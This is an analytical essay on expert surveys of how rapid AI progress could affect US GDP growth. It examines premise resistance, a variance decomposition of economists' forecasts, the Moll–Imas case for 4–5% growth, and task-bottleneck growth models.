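Some respondents thought rapid progress could shrink the economy through war, engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI systems. One economist worried that the gains would go to so few people that consumer spending would collapse, and gave −2% growth as the low end of the range for 2045–2049.

The survey told respondents to enter −100% if they thought human economic activity would cease. The economist who cited electrification put the risk of a catastrophic outcome by 2050 at 10% or more and entered −100% as the low figure. The same economist described the best case as "material utopia for all" with 20% growth.

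Risks of this kind lower the median forecast as well as the low one. If catastrophe has a 10% probability, the overall median is the 44th percentile of the outcomes without one, since (0.50 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.44. Given the typical economist's uncertainty about growth in the late 2040s, that lowers the median by about 0.3 percentage points. A 40% risk, which one superforecaster gave for human extinction if AI reaches general human-level ability, would lower it by more than two points. A person who expects either extinction or extraordinary growth can therefore give an ordinary median forecast.

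Few of the economists seem to have reasoned like this. About three-quarters of them gave a low figure of zero or higher for 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario, meaning they put the chance of a shrinking economy, let alone a catastrophe, below 10%.

Another reason for lower GDP is that people may choose to work less. One economist, explaining a forecast of labour force participation, said AI could "make us so wealthy that people prefer leisure". Karger and colleagues' summary lists people leaving work among the reasons for expecting lower output. But their leaving lowers GDP only if AI can't do their work or nobody uses it for that, and in the rapid scenario AI can do most of it. So an economist who expects leisure to reduce growth a lot must also be assuming slow adoption or weaker AI than the scenario describes.

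GDP may also leave out some of the benefits of AI. One economist pointed out that many uses of ChatGPT are free and so add nothing to recorded output. This could keep measured growth low even if people's lives improved greatly.

### Premise resistance

None of the economists whose reasons were printed openly refused to assume the rapid scenario. One came close, writing that systems based on language models would never reach that level without a fundamentally new approach. But the same economist noted that the scenario means AI "*can* actually do all those things" and forecast growth on that basis, as a conditional forecast requires.

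In other explanations, economists seem to have weakened the scenario without noticing. These explanations don't contradict it outright, but they fit a milder one better. One economist forecast TFP growth of 2% for 2045–2049 under rapid progress, partly because inequality would waste human ability: "Talent risks being locked out of the innovation economy." That is a serious problem today, but it should matter much less when automated researchers can finish years of work in days. The economist who compared AI to personal computers also expected the new AI sectors to stay small, which treats AI as one more industry rather than a possible substitute for most workers.

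The best evidence that respondents resisted the scenarios' premises is still that some assumed faster cognitive progress and slower robotics than the scenarios describe. Karger and colleagues don't say how many did this. They think the effect was limited because respondents departed from the scenarios in a consistent way and did not imagine wildly different kinds of AI.

That defence addresses only whether differing interpretations exaggerated the disagreement among economists, which is what the researchers wanted to know. If everyone departs in the same direction, the disagreement isn't exaggerated, but the median would still move.

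Under the rapid scenario, assuming faster cognitive progress is also unlikely to offset assuming worse robots. The text already has AI beating every freelance programmer and writing prize-winning novels, which leaves little room to assume faster cognitive progress, while the robots could easily be assumed to be much worse. About 59% of the American labour force works in goods production or in care and service industries, where much of the work is physical, so leaving out the robots removes a large part of the growth the scenario could produce.

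Counting every mention of regulation or slow integration as resistance would be unfair, though, because the instructions explicitly allowed for both. They listed several things that could slow adoption but nothing that could speed it up. In the rapid scenario, AI agents can run a publishing company and a film studio as well as highly competent chief executives. Firms could presumably use such agents to reorganise themselves around AI, the step that took so long with electricity. Owners, regulators and customers might still refuse, so a long delay remains possible. But an economist who simply assumes the same delay as with electricity has accepted the scenario's description of AI without accounting for how such AI could shorten the delay.

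### Two routes to a weaker scenario

An economist can also assume a weaker scenario than the one described without disputing any part of the description. If they apply the "best match" rule from the probability question to the growth question, they will imagine a world that is closer to "rapid" than to "moderate" but may fall well short of the full "rapid" scenario.

This reading is reasonable, and it follows from the economists' own probabilities. If rapid progress is unlikely, most outcomes that count as rapid will only just qualify. AI progress can be placed on a scale where the slow description is 0, the moderate one 1 and the rapid one 2, with borders halfway between them. A bell curve that matches the average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0% has its centre at about 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.73. Among the outcomes above 1.5, which count as rapid, the median is about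 1.8, and only a little over a quarter reach 2.

The effect on growth would probably be small. On the same curve, the median moderate world is at about 0.94, and the economists forecast 2.6% growth for moderate progress and 3.3% for rapid progress in 2025–2029. If growth rises steadily along the scale, moving from 1.8 to the full description at 2 adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the 2025–2029 forecast and raises the 2045–2049 forecast from 3.5% to about 3.7%. The effect could be much larger only if growth accelerated sharply near the top of the scale, for instance once AI could do nearly every task in a production process.

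Treating the scenario as unreal is less defensible. The median economist gave it only a 10% chance, and a quarter of them gave it 6.7% or less. When asked to assume something they consider that unlikely, people may say they accept it but still let their actual expectations influence their answers.

This tendency would have to be strong to explain the result by itself. Suppose an economist would forecast 6% growth for 2025–2029 if they fully accepted the rapid scenario and 2.6% under the moderate one. Giving the two equal weight produces 4.3%. To arrive at the median answer of 3.3%, the economist would have to give the rapid scenario only about a fifth of the weight:

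(3.3 − 2.6) ÷ (6.0 − 2.6) ≈ 0.21.

The survey offers some evidence of how well people handled conditional questions, because the researchers excluded a person's GDP forecasts when the unconditional one lay outside the range of the three conditional ones. After the economists had been able to review their answers, the researchers excluded the forecasts of only 3 of the 69 for 2025–2029 and 5 for 2045–2049. They didn't ask the general public to review their answers, and excluded about a quarter of the public's forecasts for the earlier period and slightly more for the later one.

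The economists could evidently keep their numbers in a sensible order, but that is an easy test to pass. Another check compared each economist's unconditional forecast with the probability-weighted average of that economist's scenario forecasts. As the paper describes it, the check flagged a response only if the gap was more than five times the unconditional forecast, which is 12.5 percentage points for someone who forecast 2.5%. An economist who took "rapid" to mean only slightly faster than "moderate" would easily pass both checks.

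The written explanations can't show whether an economist only partly accepted the rapid scenario either, because someone who goes back to assuming moderate progress will usually give reasons that sound like ordinary bottlenecks. A better test is to compare economists who think rapid progress is fairly likely with those who think it is far-fetched.

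## Whether economists who expect faster AI also expect more growth

Economists who think rapid AI progress is more likely don't, on the whole, forecast more growth under it. Economists on another panel thought rapid progress twice as likely as the survey's economists did, but forecast about the same growth under it. Within the survey, economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely gave much the same answers as the rest. This counts against premise resistance, the idea that economists forecast modest growth partly because they can't quite believe in the rapid scenario, since those who find it easier to believe should then forecast more. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, though, because someone who reads the scenario loosely will tend to find it both more likely and less dramatic.

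### A second panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) sends the same experts questions every month for three years. Between 9 February and 2 March 2026, its members answered a shorter version of the survey, with the same three scenarios and questions about GDP growth, labour force participation and wealth inequality. Karger and colleagues compared the panel's answers with those from the full survey.

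The 54 LEAP economists specialise in AI, unlike most of the economists in the survey, and are probably more prominent. Of the 68 economists who originally joined the panel, 79% were professors. Their median citation count was 2,200, while 42% of the economists in the survey had fewer than 1,000 citations. LEAP also includes 51 computer scientists and 126 AI experts from industry and policy. The table gives each group's median answers.

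| | Survey economists | LEAP economists | LEAP computer scientists | LEAP AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rapid scenario | 10% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Growth to 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Growth to 2030, rapid | 3.3% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Growth to 2050, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Growth to 2050, rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% |

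The LEAP economists' growth response was 0.5 percentage points for 2030, compared with 0.8 in the survey. For 2050, it was 1.0 in both groups. Even the LEAP economists' slightly higher 2050 forecast under the rapid scenario may come from a difference in method, because Karger and colleagues weighted the survey answers but apparently not the LEAP ones. Without weights, the survey's economists forecast 3.5% for 2030 and 4.0% for 2050, so the LEAP economists' forecast was lower for 2030 and the same for 2050.

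Premise resistance could have produced a noticeably higher number. An economist torn between forecasts of 6% for the rapid scenario and 2.6% for the moderate one would arrive at the survey's 3.3% by giving the rapid scenario about a fifth of the weight. If that weight rose in proportion to the scenario's probability, then doubling the probability from 10% to 20% would double the weight and raise the forecast to

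2.6 + 0.41 × (6.0 − 2.6) ≈ 4.0.

The LEAP economists' median forecast was 3.0%. It differs from 4.0% in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts, but this doesn't clearly refute the theory. Nobody knows how resistance varies with probability, and a median of 54 answers, a quarter of them at 4.8% or higher, is too imprecise to rule out 4.0%.

The computer scientists fit this pattern even less well. They thought the rapid scenario less likely than the LEAP economists did, yet their growth response was 2.0 points for 2030 and 2.5 for 2050. A quarter of them forecast at least 9.3% growth to 2030 under the scenario. Evidently people can consider a scenario unlikely and still forecast large effects from it. Computer scientists may be better than economists at imagining what such AI could do, or worse at judging how slowly an economy changes, but we can't tell which from their forecasts.

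### The years the survey left out

Karger and colleagues compare LEAP's 2050 forecasts directly with their own for 2045–2049, but the two questions may have covered different periods. Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took both surveys, writes in the blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that LEAP asked for average growth from 2030 to 2050.

If so, the LEAP answers cover the years for which the main survey has no forecasts, when growth could have boomed and then slowed. Five years of 10% growth and fifteen years of 3.5% would average about 5.1% a year over the two decades. The median LEAP economist forecast 4.0%, so the typical economist probably didn't expect a boom of that size before the slow growth after 2045. Some may have, since a quarter forecast at least 5.6%.

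If the response averaged one point over twenty years, the economy would be about 21% larger in 2050 than otherwise. Karger and colleagues calculated a similar figure, 25%, by drawing a straight line between their two forecast periods, so the straight-line assumption may be less misleading than it looked.

### Later answers

LEAP asked about growth again between 16 June and 7 July 2026, this time for advanced economies as a group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecast across all of LEAP's expert groups was 5% growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Growth has averaged about 2% a year over the past two decades. In February, the same groups' median forecast for the United States in 2050 was also 5.0%, with a one-in-ten chance of at least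 8.6%. The two questions differ, but the answers don't suggest that experts became much more optimistic about growth over those months.

The summer forecasts for poorer countries show that experts did more than add a few points everywhere. The median expert expected emerging and developing economies to grow by close to 6% in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty. That argument depends on robots good enough to replace factory workers, which suggests that at least some respondents took that part of the scenario seriously.

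A more recent result is less informative about growth because the survey question was about how the world would look, not about GDP. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (October 2026) reports that about 80% of each group the institute surveyed expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. Someone who expects superhuman AI but very slow adoption could give the same answer as someone who expects AI to stall, so the figure doesn't separate doubts about AI's capability from doubts about its effects.

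### Dividing the survey's economists by what they expect of AI

Comparing LEAP with the survey means comparing different people at slightly different times. Karger and colleagues also compared respondents within their own sample, splitting them at the median probability they gave to rapid progress. Economists above the median had slightly higher unconditional growth forecasts, which fits their expectation of faster AI, but the two halves' forecasts overlapped heavily. They also found no large differences between the halves in forecasts of labour force participation.

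Economists who thought the rapid scenario relatively likely forecast, if anything, higher labour force participation under it. They expected 56.0% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 54.3% among economists who thought the scenario relatively unlikely. AI experts, superforecasters and the general public differed in the same direction, for both 2030 and 2050. Among superforecasters, the gap for 2050 was eight points (58.0% against 50.0%), though that comparison rests on only 34 people.

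One reason could be that respondents read the scenario differently. A respondent who counts any world just past the border with "moderate" as rapid will find rapid progress fairly likely and expect its effects to be fairly mild. Another might require nearly everything in the description, including robots that can fix plumbing anywhere in the world, and so give a low probability but expect large effects. These differences would make probability and growth forecasts move in opposite directions, which could hide premise resistance, since that should make them move together. The ranges overlap too much for the participation figures to establish this, but the figures are a reason not to treat the lack of a difference in the growth forecasts as proof that everyone accepted the premise.

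Splitting the economists by their growth forecasts instead gives a much sharper contrast. The 16 economists who forecast growth of at least 5% to 2030 under the rapid scenario also expected only 46.6% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 58.0% among the others. The first group seem to have a consistent picture, in which AI replaces much of the workforce and output still grows quickly. They expected lower participation in 2050 even without assuming rapid progress by 2030, at 53.3% compared with 60.0%. This suggests that they had a different view of AI's eventual effect on work, and were not only following the scenario's text further than their colleagues.

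### Cunningham's claim and the survey's answer

Published growth forecasts vary widely, and economists and technologists have disagreed about whether different expectations for AI explain the variation. After collecting such forecasts in October 2025, Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI would improve, and less over how quickly firms would adopt it or how well it could replace human services.

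Acemoglu's estimate is near the bottom of the published range, and Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek are much more optimistic, but Karger and colleagues point out that the three largely agree on the theory. They apply it to very different kinds of AI. If almost all tasks were automated in Acemoglu's model, its growth estimate would presumably be much larger too.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the people they surveyed. They used a variance decomposition, which divides the variance of a set of forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean) among its sources.

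The calculation starts with each economist's unconditional and rapid-scenario growth forecasts, both of which include a low, middle and high figure. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of three figures. They had not asked for low and high figures under the slow and moderate scenarios, so they combined those two and worked out what the economist must have expected there for the answers to fit together. With the median growth forecasts and the average probability of 14%, for instance, expected growth without rapid progress is

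(2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) ÷ 0.86 ≈ 2.4.

Next, the researchers pooled the economists. In effect, they picked an economist at random, drew a scenario using that economist's probabilities, and drew a growth rate from the same economist's curve for that scenario. The resulting growth rates vary for four reasons. Call the growth rate *Y*, an economist's probability for the rapid scenario *p*, and the gap between average expected growth with and without rapid progress *d*. Then

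Var(*Y*) = *U* + *D* + *d*² × mean of *p*(1 − *p*) + *d*² × Var(*p*).

*U* is each economist's own uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known. *D* is the disagreement between economists about growth within a given scenario. The third term comes from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and the last comes from disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are. The economists' answers give the following shares.

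| Source of variance in growth forecasts | To 2030 | To 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario (*U*) | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement within a scenario (*D*) | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. Even if they knew that rapid progress would not happen, the standard deviation of their combined growth forecast for 2030 would fall only from 1.49 to 1.36 points.

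Cunningham's claim is about disagreement, so Karger and colleagues compared the second and fourth rows. For 2030, disagreement about growth within scenarios accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 0.3%. They concluded that economists disagree much more about AI's effects than about how fast it will improve. The AI experts' figures for 2030 are similar, at 14.3% and 0.5%.

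### Why the second number is so small

The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%. They expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher if rapid progress happened, so moving from a 6.7% chance to a 20% chance raises expected growth by just 0.13 points. Their unconditional forecasts varied far more, with the middle half between 2.0% and 3.0%.

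If the economists had expected five more percentage points of growth from rapid progress, the same disagreement about AI would have changed expected growth by about 0.67 points. Disagreement about AI can contribute little to the decomposition when respondents say that AI has little effect on growth.

The formula makes this precise. Disagreement about the scenarios contributes *d*² × Var(*p*), so the size of the growth gap enters as a square. The published shares imply that *d* was about 0.97 points and that the standard deviation of the economists' probabilities was about 8 percentage points, making Var(*p*) roughly 0.007. The total variance was 1.494², or 2.23. With a one-point gap, disagreement about the scenarios contributes

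1² × 0.007 ÷ 2.23 ≈ 0.3%.

With a five-point gap it contributes 25 times as much in absolute terms, 0.175 instead of 0.007. The total variance also rises, to about 5.1, because not knowing which scenario will happen now matters a lot more to each economist. The share due to disagreement about the scenarios is then

5² × 0.007 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 3.4%.

If disagreement within the scenarios stays the same, its share falls from 16% to 7%, even though nobody's opinion about the speed of AI progress has changed. It is still the larger of the two, but it is twice as large instead of about fifty times as large.

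Karger and colleagues give a worked example with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth with it and 2% without it. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth with it and 2.4% without it. The average gap between the scenarios is a little over five points. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement within scenarios for only 3.1%. So the method can produce the result Cunningham would expect, provided that forecasters expect rapid progress to make a big difference to growth.

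The example also has more disagreement over probabilities than the survey does. With the survey's narrow spread of probabilities, the gap would have to be about seven points for the two kinds of disagreement to matter equally. LEAP's economists were more divided over rapid progress, and the middle half gave it a probability between 10% and 30%. With a spread like that, and the same disagreement within scenarios, a gap of four or five points would be enough.

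The 0.3% therefore can't help distinguish between the three explanations of the small growth response. Bottlenecks, premise resistance and anchoring would each shrink *d*, and all of them would shrink the last term of the formula by the same amount. If an economist who really expected 10% growth wrote down 3.5% because the chart showed 2.4%, the decomposition would treat 3.5% as that economist's view. Because the decomposition takes the growth response as given, it can't be evidence that the response is right or that economists reached it by thinking carefully about bottlenecks.

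### Missing economists

The method may also have removed some of the economists for whom rapid progress mattered most. For example, an economist might give rapid progress an 8% chance and expect 10% growth if it happens. Otherwise, the economist expects about 2.5%, with a standard deviation of one point. These views are consistent, but an 8% chance is too small to show up clearly in the figures the researchers collected. The economist's unconditional 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would be about 1.3%, 2.6% and 4.5%, and a bell curve fitted to them has a variance of only about 1.6.

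The gap between the scenarios alone accounts for more than that:

0.08 × 0.92 × (10 − 2.5)² ≈ 4.1.

The method could reconcile the answers only by giving growth in the other scenarios a negative variance, which is impossible. Karger and colleagues labelled such cases incoherent and excluded them, but acknowledged in a footnote that the problem might be the fitted curves rather than the person's beliefs.

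They excluded 7% of the economists' answers and 22% of the AI experts' answers on growth to 2030, and 16% and 13% on growth to 2050. Some of these respondents may well have been inconsistent. But the procedure is especially likely to exclude people who think rapid progress is unlikely but would have enormous consequences, and including them would have increased *d*. The researchers also capped growth at 10% a year in the pooled distributions to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the variance. That is sensible in most surveys, but the dispute here is partly about how seriously to take the extreme forecasts.

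### What else counts as disagreement about economics

Much of the 16.1% has little to do with highly capable AI. Only 5.6 points come from disagreement about growth under the rapid scenario, while the other 10.5 come from the slow and moderate scenarios combined. Two economists who differ over immigration, interest rates or the federal budget will forecast different growth in those two scenarios even if they agree completely about AI. In their abstract, Karger and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to beliefs about the effects of "highly capable AI systems", but that describes only about a third of this component. That third is still much larger than 0.3%.

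Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also misclassifies some of the disagreement about AI capabilities. The economists disagreed strongly about which of the two was more likely, with the middle half putting the chance of slow progress anywhere from 16.8% to 60%, but the decomposition counts this as disagreement within a scenario. It probably accounts for about 1% of the total variance, since growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. Counting it as disagreement about AI would raise that category's share to several times the published 0.3%, though disagreement about growth would still be around ten times larger.

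Economists may also have pictured different kinds of AI when assuming "rapid" progress, since each scenario bundles many abilities together, from writing software to repairing plumbing. Their disagreement about AI could then be mistaken for disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues concede that this would weaken their case against Cunningham, but think the effect was limited because respondents mostly departed from the scenarios in the same direction.

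That reply works less well for 2050 than for 2030, because the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. Two economists can agree on every detail of the rapid scenario but still disagree about AI in 2040, and the decomposition counts that as disagreement about the economic effects of a given level of AI.

The superforecaster Bayesian Investor, for example, gave rapid progress a 49% chance in LEAP and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a range of 11% to 85%. (Bayesian Investor has no record of their answers to the main survey.) That forecast depended little on whether progress by 2030 was moderate or rapid. In either case, Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s. A decomposition based on the 2030 scenarios would therefore attribute most of the disagreement between Bayesian Investor and the median economist to economics,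 even though much of it may be about what AI will be able to do after 2030.

The same post questions whether anyone can separate the two subjects over such a long period. AI that can set up and run companies could speed up adoption, because the new firms could take customers from older ones that haven't yet reorganised. An economist who expects adoption to take decades might hold a firm view about institutions, or might not be imagining AI that capable. A survey would record the same low growth forecast in both cases.

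Cunningham was also explaining a different set of forecasts from Karger and colleagues. His collection includes estimates that differ by a factor of several hundred, made by people with very different ideas of what AI will be able to do. The economists in the survey had much more similar views. Most gave rapid progress a low probability, and few expected it to raise growth dramatically. Expectations about capabilities may explain most of the difference between Acemoglu and the technologists, while views about AI's effect on growth may explain most of the difference among the survey's respondents. Karger and colleagues say that their sample and scenarios may have missed the most extreme beliefs about rapid progress.

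The comparison between LEAP's economists and computer scientists is easier to interpret than either argument, because it doesn't rely on bell curves. The computer scientists gave rapid progress a slightly lower probability than the economists did, but expected considerably more growth from it. So, at least between these two groups, disagreement about whether rapid progress will happen doesn't explain the difference in growth forecasts, though differences in what people imagine when asked to assume it could.

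### Whether rapid progress has come to seem more likely

The survey's median probability of 10% for the rapid scenario may have started to go out of date before the survey closed. LEAP asked its questions in February 2026, when the survey had been open for four months. Its superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 15%, compared with 10% in the survey. For all experts, the figures were 20% and 10%. Karger and colleagues see this as early evidence that people have begun to expect faster AI progress, but they add that differences in who was sampled could also explain the gap. The general public's answers barely differed, at 20% and 19%.

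A higher probability of rapid progress would not by itself raise economists' unconditional growth forecasts much. Their answers imply that growth would be about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it, so raising the average probability from 14% to 50% would add only about 0.35 points to expected growth. If the gap were five points, the same change would add 1.8 points.

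## Two economists who accept rapid AI progress and still expect 4–5% growth

Survey answers can't show whether an economist really imagined the rapid scenario or drifted back to a milder one. This is less of a problem with economists who already believe in rapid progress. In their September 2026 essay *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Benjamin Moll of the London School of Economics and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and write that the capabilities explosion technologists predicted is already happening. They cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline.

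The two economists already accept rapid AI progress, so doubt about that premise can't explain their forecast of 4–5% growth. But they may not accept everything in the survey's rapid scenario. Their list of obstacles includes "messy jobs" that AI does not fully automate, which is hard to reconcile with the scenario's robots that can fix the plumbing in any home by 2030.

Their baseline of 4–5% is also higher than the survey's medians of 3.3% and 3.5%, and it applies to roughly 2026–2041, most of which the survey didn't cover. They start from the current rate of about 2% and add two to three percentage points for AI, compared with about one in the survey. Believing in rapid progress may therefore raise an economist's forecast somewhat, but theirs is still far below 10%.

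Moll and Imas say the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast, but Moll has bet money on part of the claim. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll pays the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033, and otherwise receives $10,000. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. At those odds, Moll would gain on average if the chance of such growth is below 20%. Moll would still win if growth reached 12%, so the bet is better evidence of Moll's confidence that growth will stay below 15% than of confidence in the 4–5% baseline.

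### From levels to growth rates

At the start of the essay, Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years before working out the annual growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make the country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth starts near 2% and speeds up gradually, it has to exceed these averages in later years to reach the same level.

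They bet that most people would give much lower growth rates if they thought about levels first. The 2026 survey offers some support for this, since economists' dollar forecasts of the middle household's income implied far slower growth than their percentage forecasts of GDP growth. But this doesn't show which answer is better. A tenfold rise in 15 years feels absurd partly because it has never happened, and someone who rejects it for that reason alone is relying on history rather than on anything particular about AI.

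### Why growth theory allows an explosion

Moll and Imas concede that standard growth theory doesn't rule out double-digit growth. They can generate explosive growth in a modified version of the Solow model, the textbook account of how investment raises output.

In the ordinary model, a country that keeps adding machines gets less and less from each one because it runs out of people to work with them. If the machines can also do the people's work, this limit disappears, and twice as many machines produce twice as much output. Growth then depends on how fast the country can build machines and how fast they improve:

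growth = investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation + improvement in machines.

Some plausible values show how much depends on the last term. If a country invests 20% of its GDP, each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually, then

0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 3%.

An economy that no longer needed workers would therefore grow at only 3% a year if its machines never improved. If they improved by 10% a year, growth would start at about 13% and then rise, because better machines also produce more output to invest. Full automation makes explosive growth possible, but the speed depends on factors such as how fast the machines improve.

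### What would have to be true

Moll and Imas argue that theories of explosive growth need five conditions to hold at the same time. The first is fast automation across the whole economy, which requires firms to change how they work and AI to become more capable.

The second is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. GDP growth is roughly an average of growth across industries, weighted by how much people spend on each. An industry with 10% of spending that grows by 50% a year adds 5 points to GDP growth. If its prices fall so far that its share drops to 2%, the same growth adds only 1 point. Spending then shifts to whatever remains scarce, such as land or work that people want a human to do. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas called this kind of work the relational sector, where human involvement is part of what customers pay for.

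Something similar has already happened with computers. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*). Computing became so cheap that businesses used far more of it while spending a smaller share of their income on it.

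Third, someone must buy the output, and firms must expect enough sales to justify investing. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas discusses the writer Martin Ford's argument that mass production cannot survive if people lose the wages they use to buy its products. This condition seems a weaker reason to expect low growth than the first two. When firms save on wages, they lower prices or make higher profits, which their owners can spend or invest. Demand falls short only if the owners hoard much of the money and governments and central banks don't make up the difference.

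The fourth condition is that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value that AI creates. The dependence between tasks that slows growth also creates this danger, because an attack on one essential system can stop everything that relies on it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of someone using a superhuman AI programmer to hack the financial system.

The fifth condition is that AI automates research and development and makes technology advance explosively. Even if all five held, measured GDP could leave out part of the improvement in people's lives. Trammell, an economist who studies growth and AI, argues that future GDP growth and prosperity are less closely connected than many people realise.

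The claim that *all five* conditions must hold is probably too strong. If firms automated enough of the economy within a decade, the one-time gain could bring double-digit growth for that decade without any explosion in research. How large that gain could be depends on the tasks that remain unautomated.

### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Suppose a clinic spends half its budget on diagnosis and paperwork and half on nursing and surgery. AI makes diagnosis and paperwork free. If every patient still needs the same amount of each service, the clinic can spend its whole budget on nursing and surgery and treat twice as many patients. Making diagnosis another thousand times faster would not let it treat more patients, because nursing and surgery are now the bottleneck.

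The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If the price of one task halves relative to another, firms use 2^σ times as much of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 they use all tasks in fixed proportions, as in the clinic. At σ = 0.5 they use about 41% more of the cheaper task relative to the other. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and no amount of one can fully replace another.

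The standard formula for the cost *c* of producing one unit of output, given a price *p* and a fixed weight *a* for each task *i*, is

c = (Σ aᵢ pᵢ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)).

Each task's share of total cost is its term in the sum divided by the whole sum. If tasks with a combined cost share *s* become free, their terms fall to zero and a fraction 1 − *s* of the sum remains. Unit cost therefore falls to

(1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

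of its old level. The same workers and machines can produce more output in inverse proportion, provided they all move to the tasks that still cost something.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Unit cost, σ near 0 | Output, σ near 0 | Unit cost, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 1.4 times | 0.49 | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2 times | 0.25 | 4 times |
| 90% | 0.10 | 10 times | 0.01 | 100 times |

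These limits apply to the *level* of output, even if AI does the free tasks infinitely well. If σ were 1 or higher, there would be no limit, because firms could substitute the free tasks for the others indefinitely.

### Weak links and where the freed workers go

Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti build their growth model around weak links, Jones's term for bottlenecks. In a well-known example, the failure of a small rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the otherwise working space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

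Their baseline value for σ is 0.3, which they infer from estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. Those estimates mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, but they should overstate σ because they include the effect of firms automating additional tasks.

In one exercise, they suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at everything a remote worker with a computer could do, which they treat as half of all paid work, or about a third of GDP. GDP rises by only 18%.

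The formula above gives nearly 80% for the same case because it assumes that the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti leave the inputs to every other task unchanged, so their exponent is σ/(1−σ) instead of 1/(1−σ). If the freed third of the economy's resources moves to the remaining tasks, those tasks have 1.5 times as much labour and capital as before, and output is 1.5 times what it would be otherwise. In the clinic example, if the people who used to do the paperwork go home instead of retraining as nurses, and σ is near zero, the clinic treats no more patients than before.

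Redeployment matters more as AI takes over more of the economy. If the work behind 95% of costs became free, output at σ = 0.3 would rise to about 3.6 times its old level with none of the freed resources moved to the remaining work, and to about 70 times with all of them moved. Neither extreme is realistic, since some people would stop working and others would be bad at the remaining jobs. The survey's participation forecasts suggest that economists expected most displaced workers to find other work.

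To forecast growth over time, Jones and Tonetti use a fuller model in which workers do move to the remaining tasks and automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas. If AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

That version describes business as usual, not the rapid scenario. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (The mathematics allows this, but it really means that the model has stopped describing an economy.)

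So weak links alone don't hold growth down to 4–5% for the next 15 years, let alone to the 3.5% that surveyed economists expected for the late 2040s. The model gives considerably faster growth when machines improve that quickly. The fast version also assumes that the whole economy can automate like the computer industry, which someone who expects slow adoption would deny.

The calibration is also sensitive to the estimated rate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic". In the business-wide data, they estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performed. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

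### Working backwards from the survey

The same formula can show how much automation the survey's forecasts imply. On the medians, the US economy in 2050 is about 25% larger under the rapid scenario than in the unconditional forecast, and about 40% larger than under the slow scenario. If σ is near zero, the share of costs that would have to become free is

1 − 1/1.25 = 20%, or 1 − 1/1.40 ≈ 29%.

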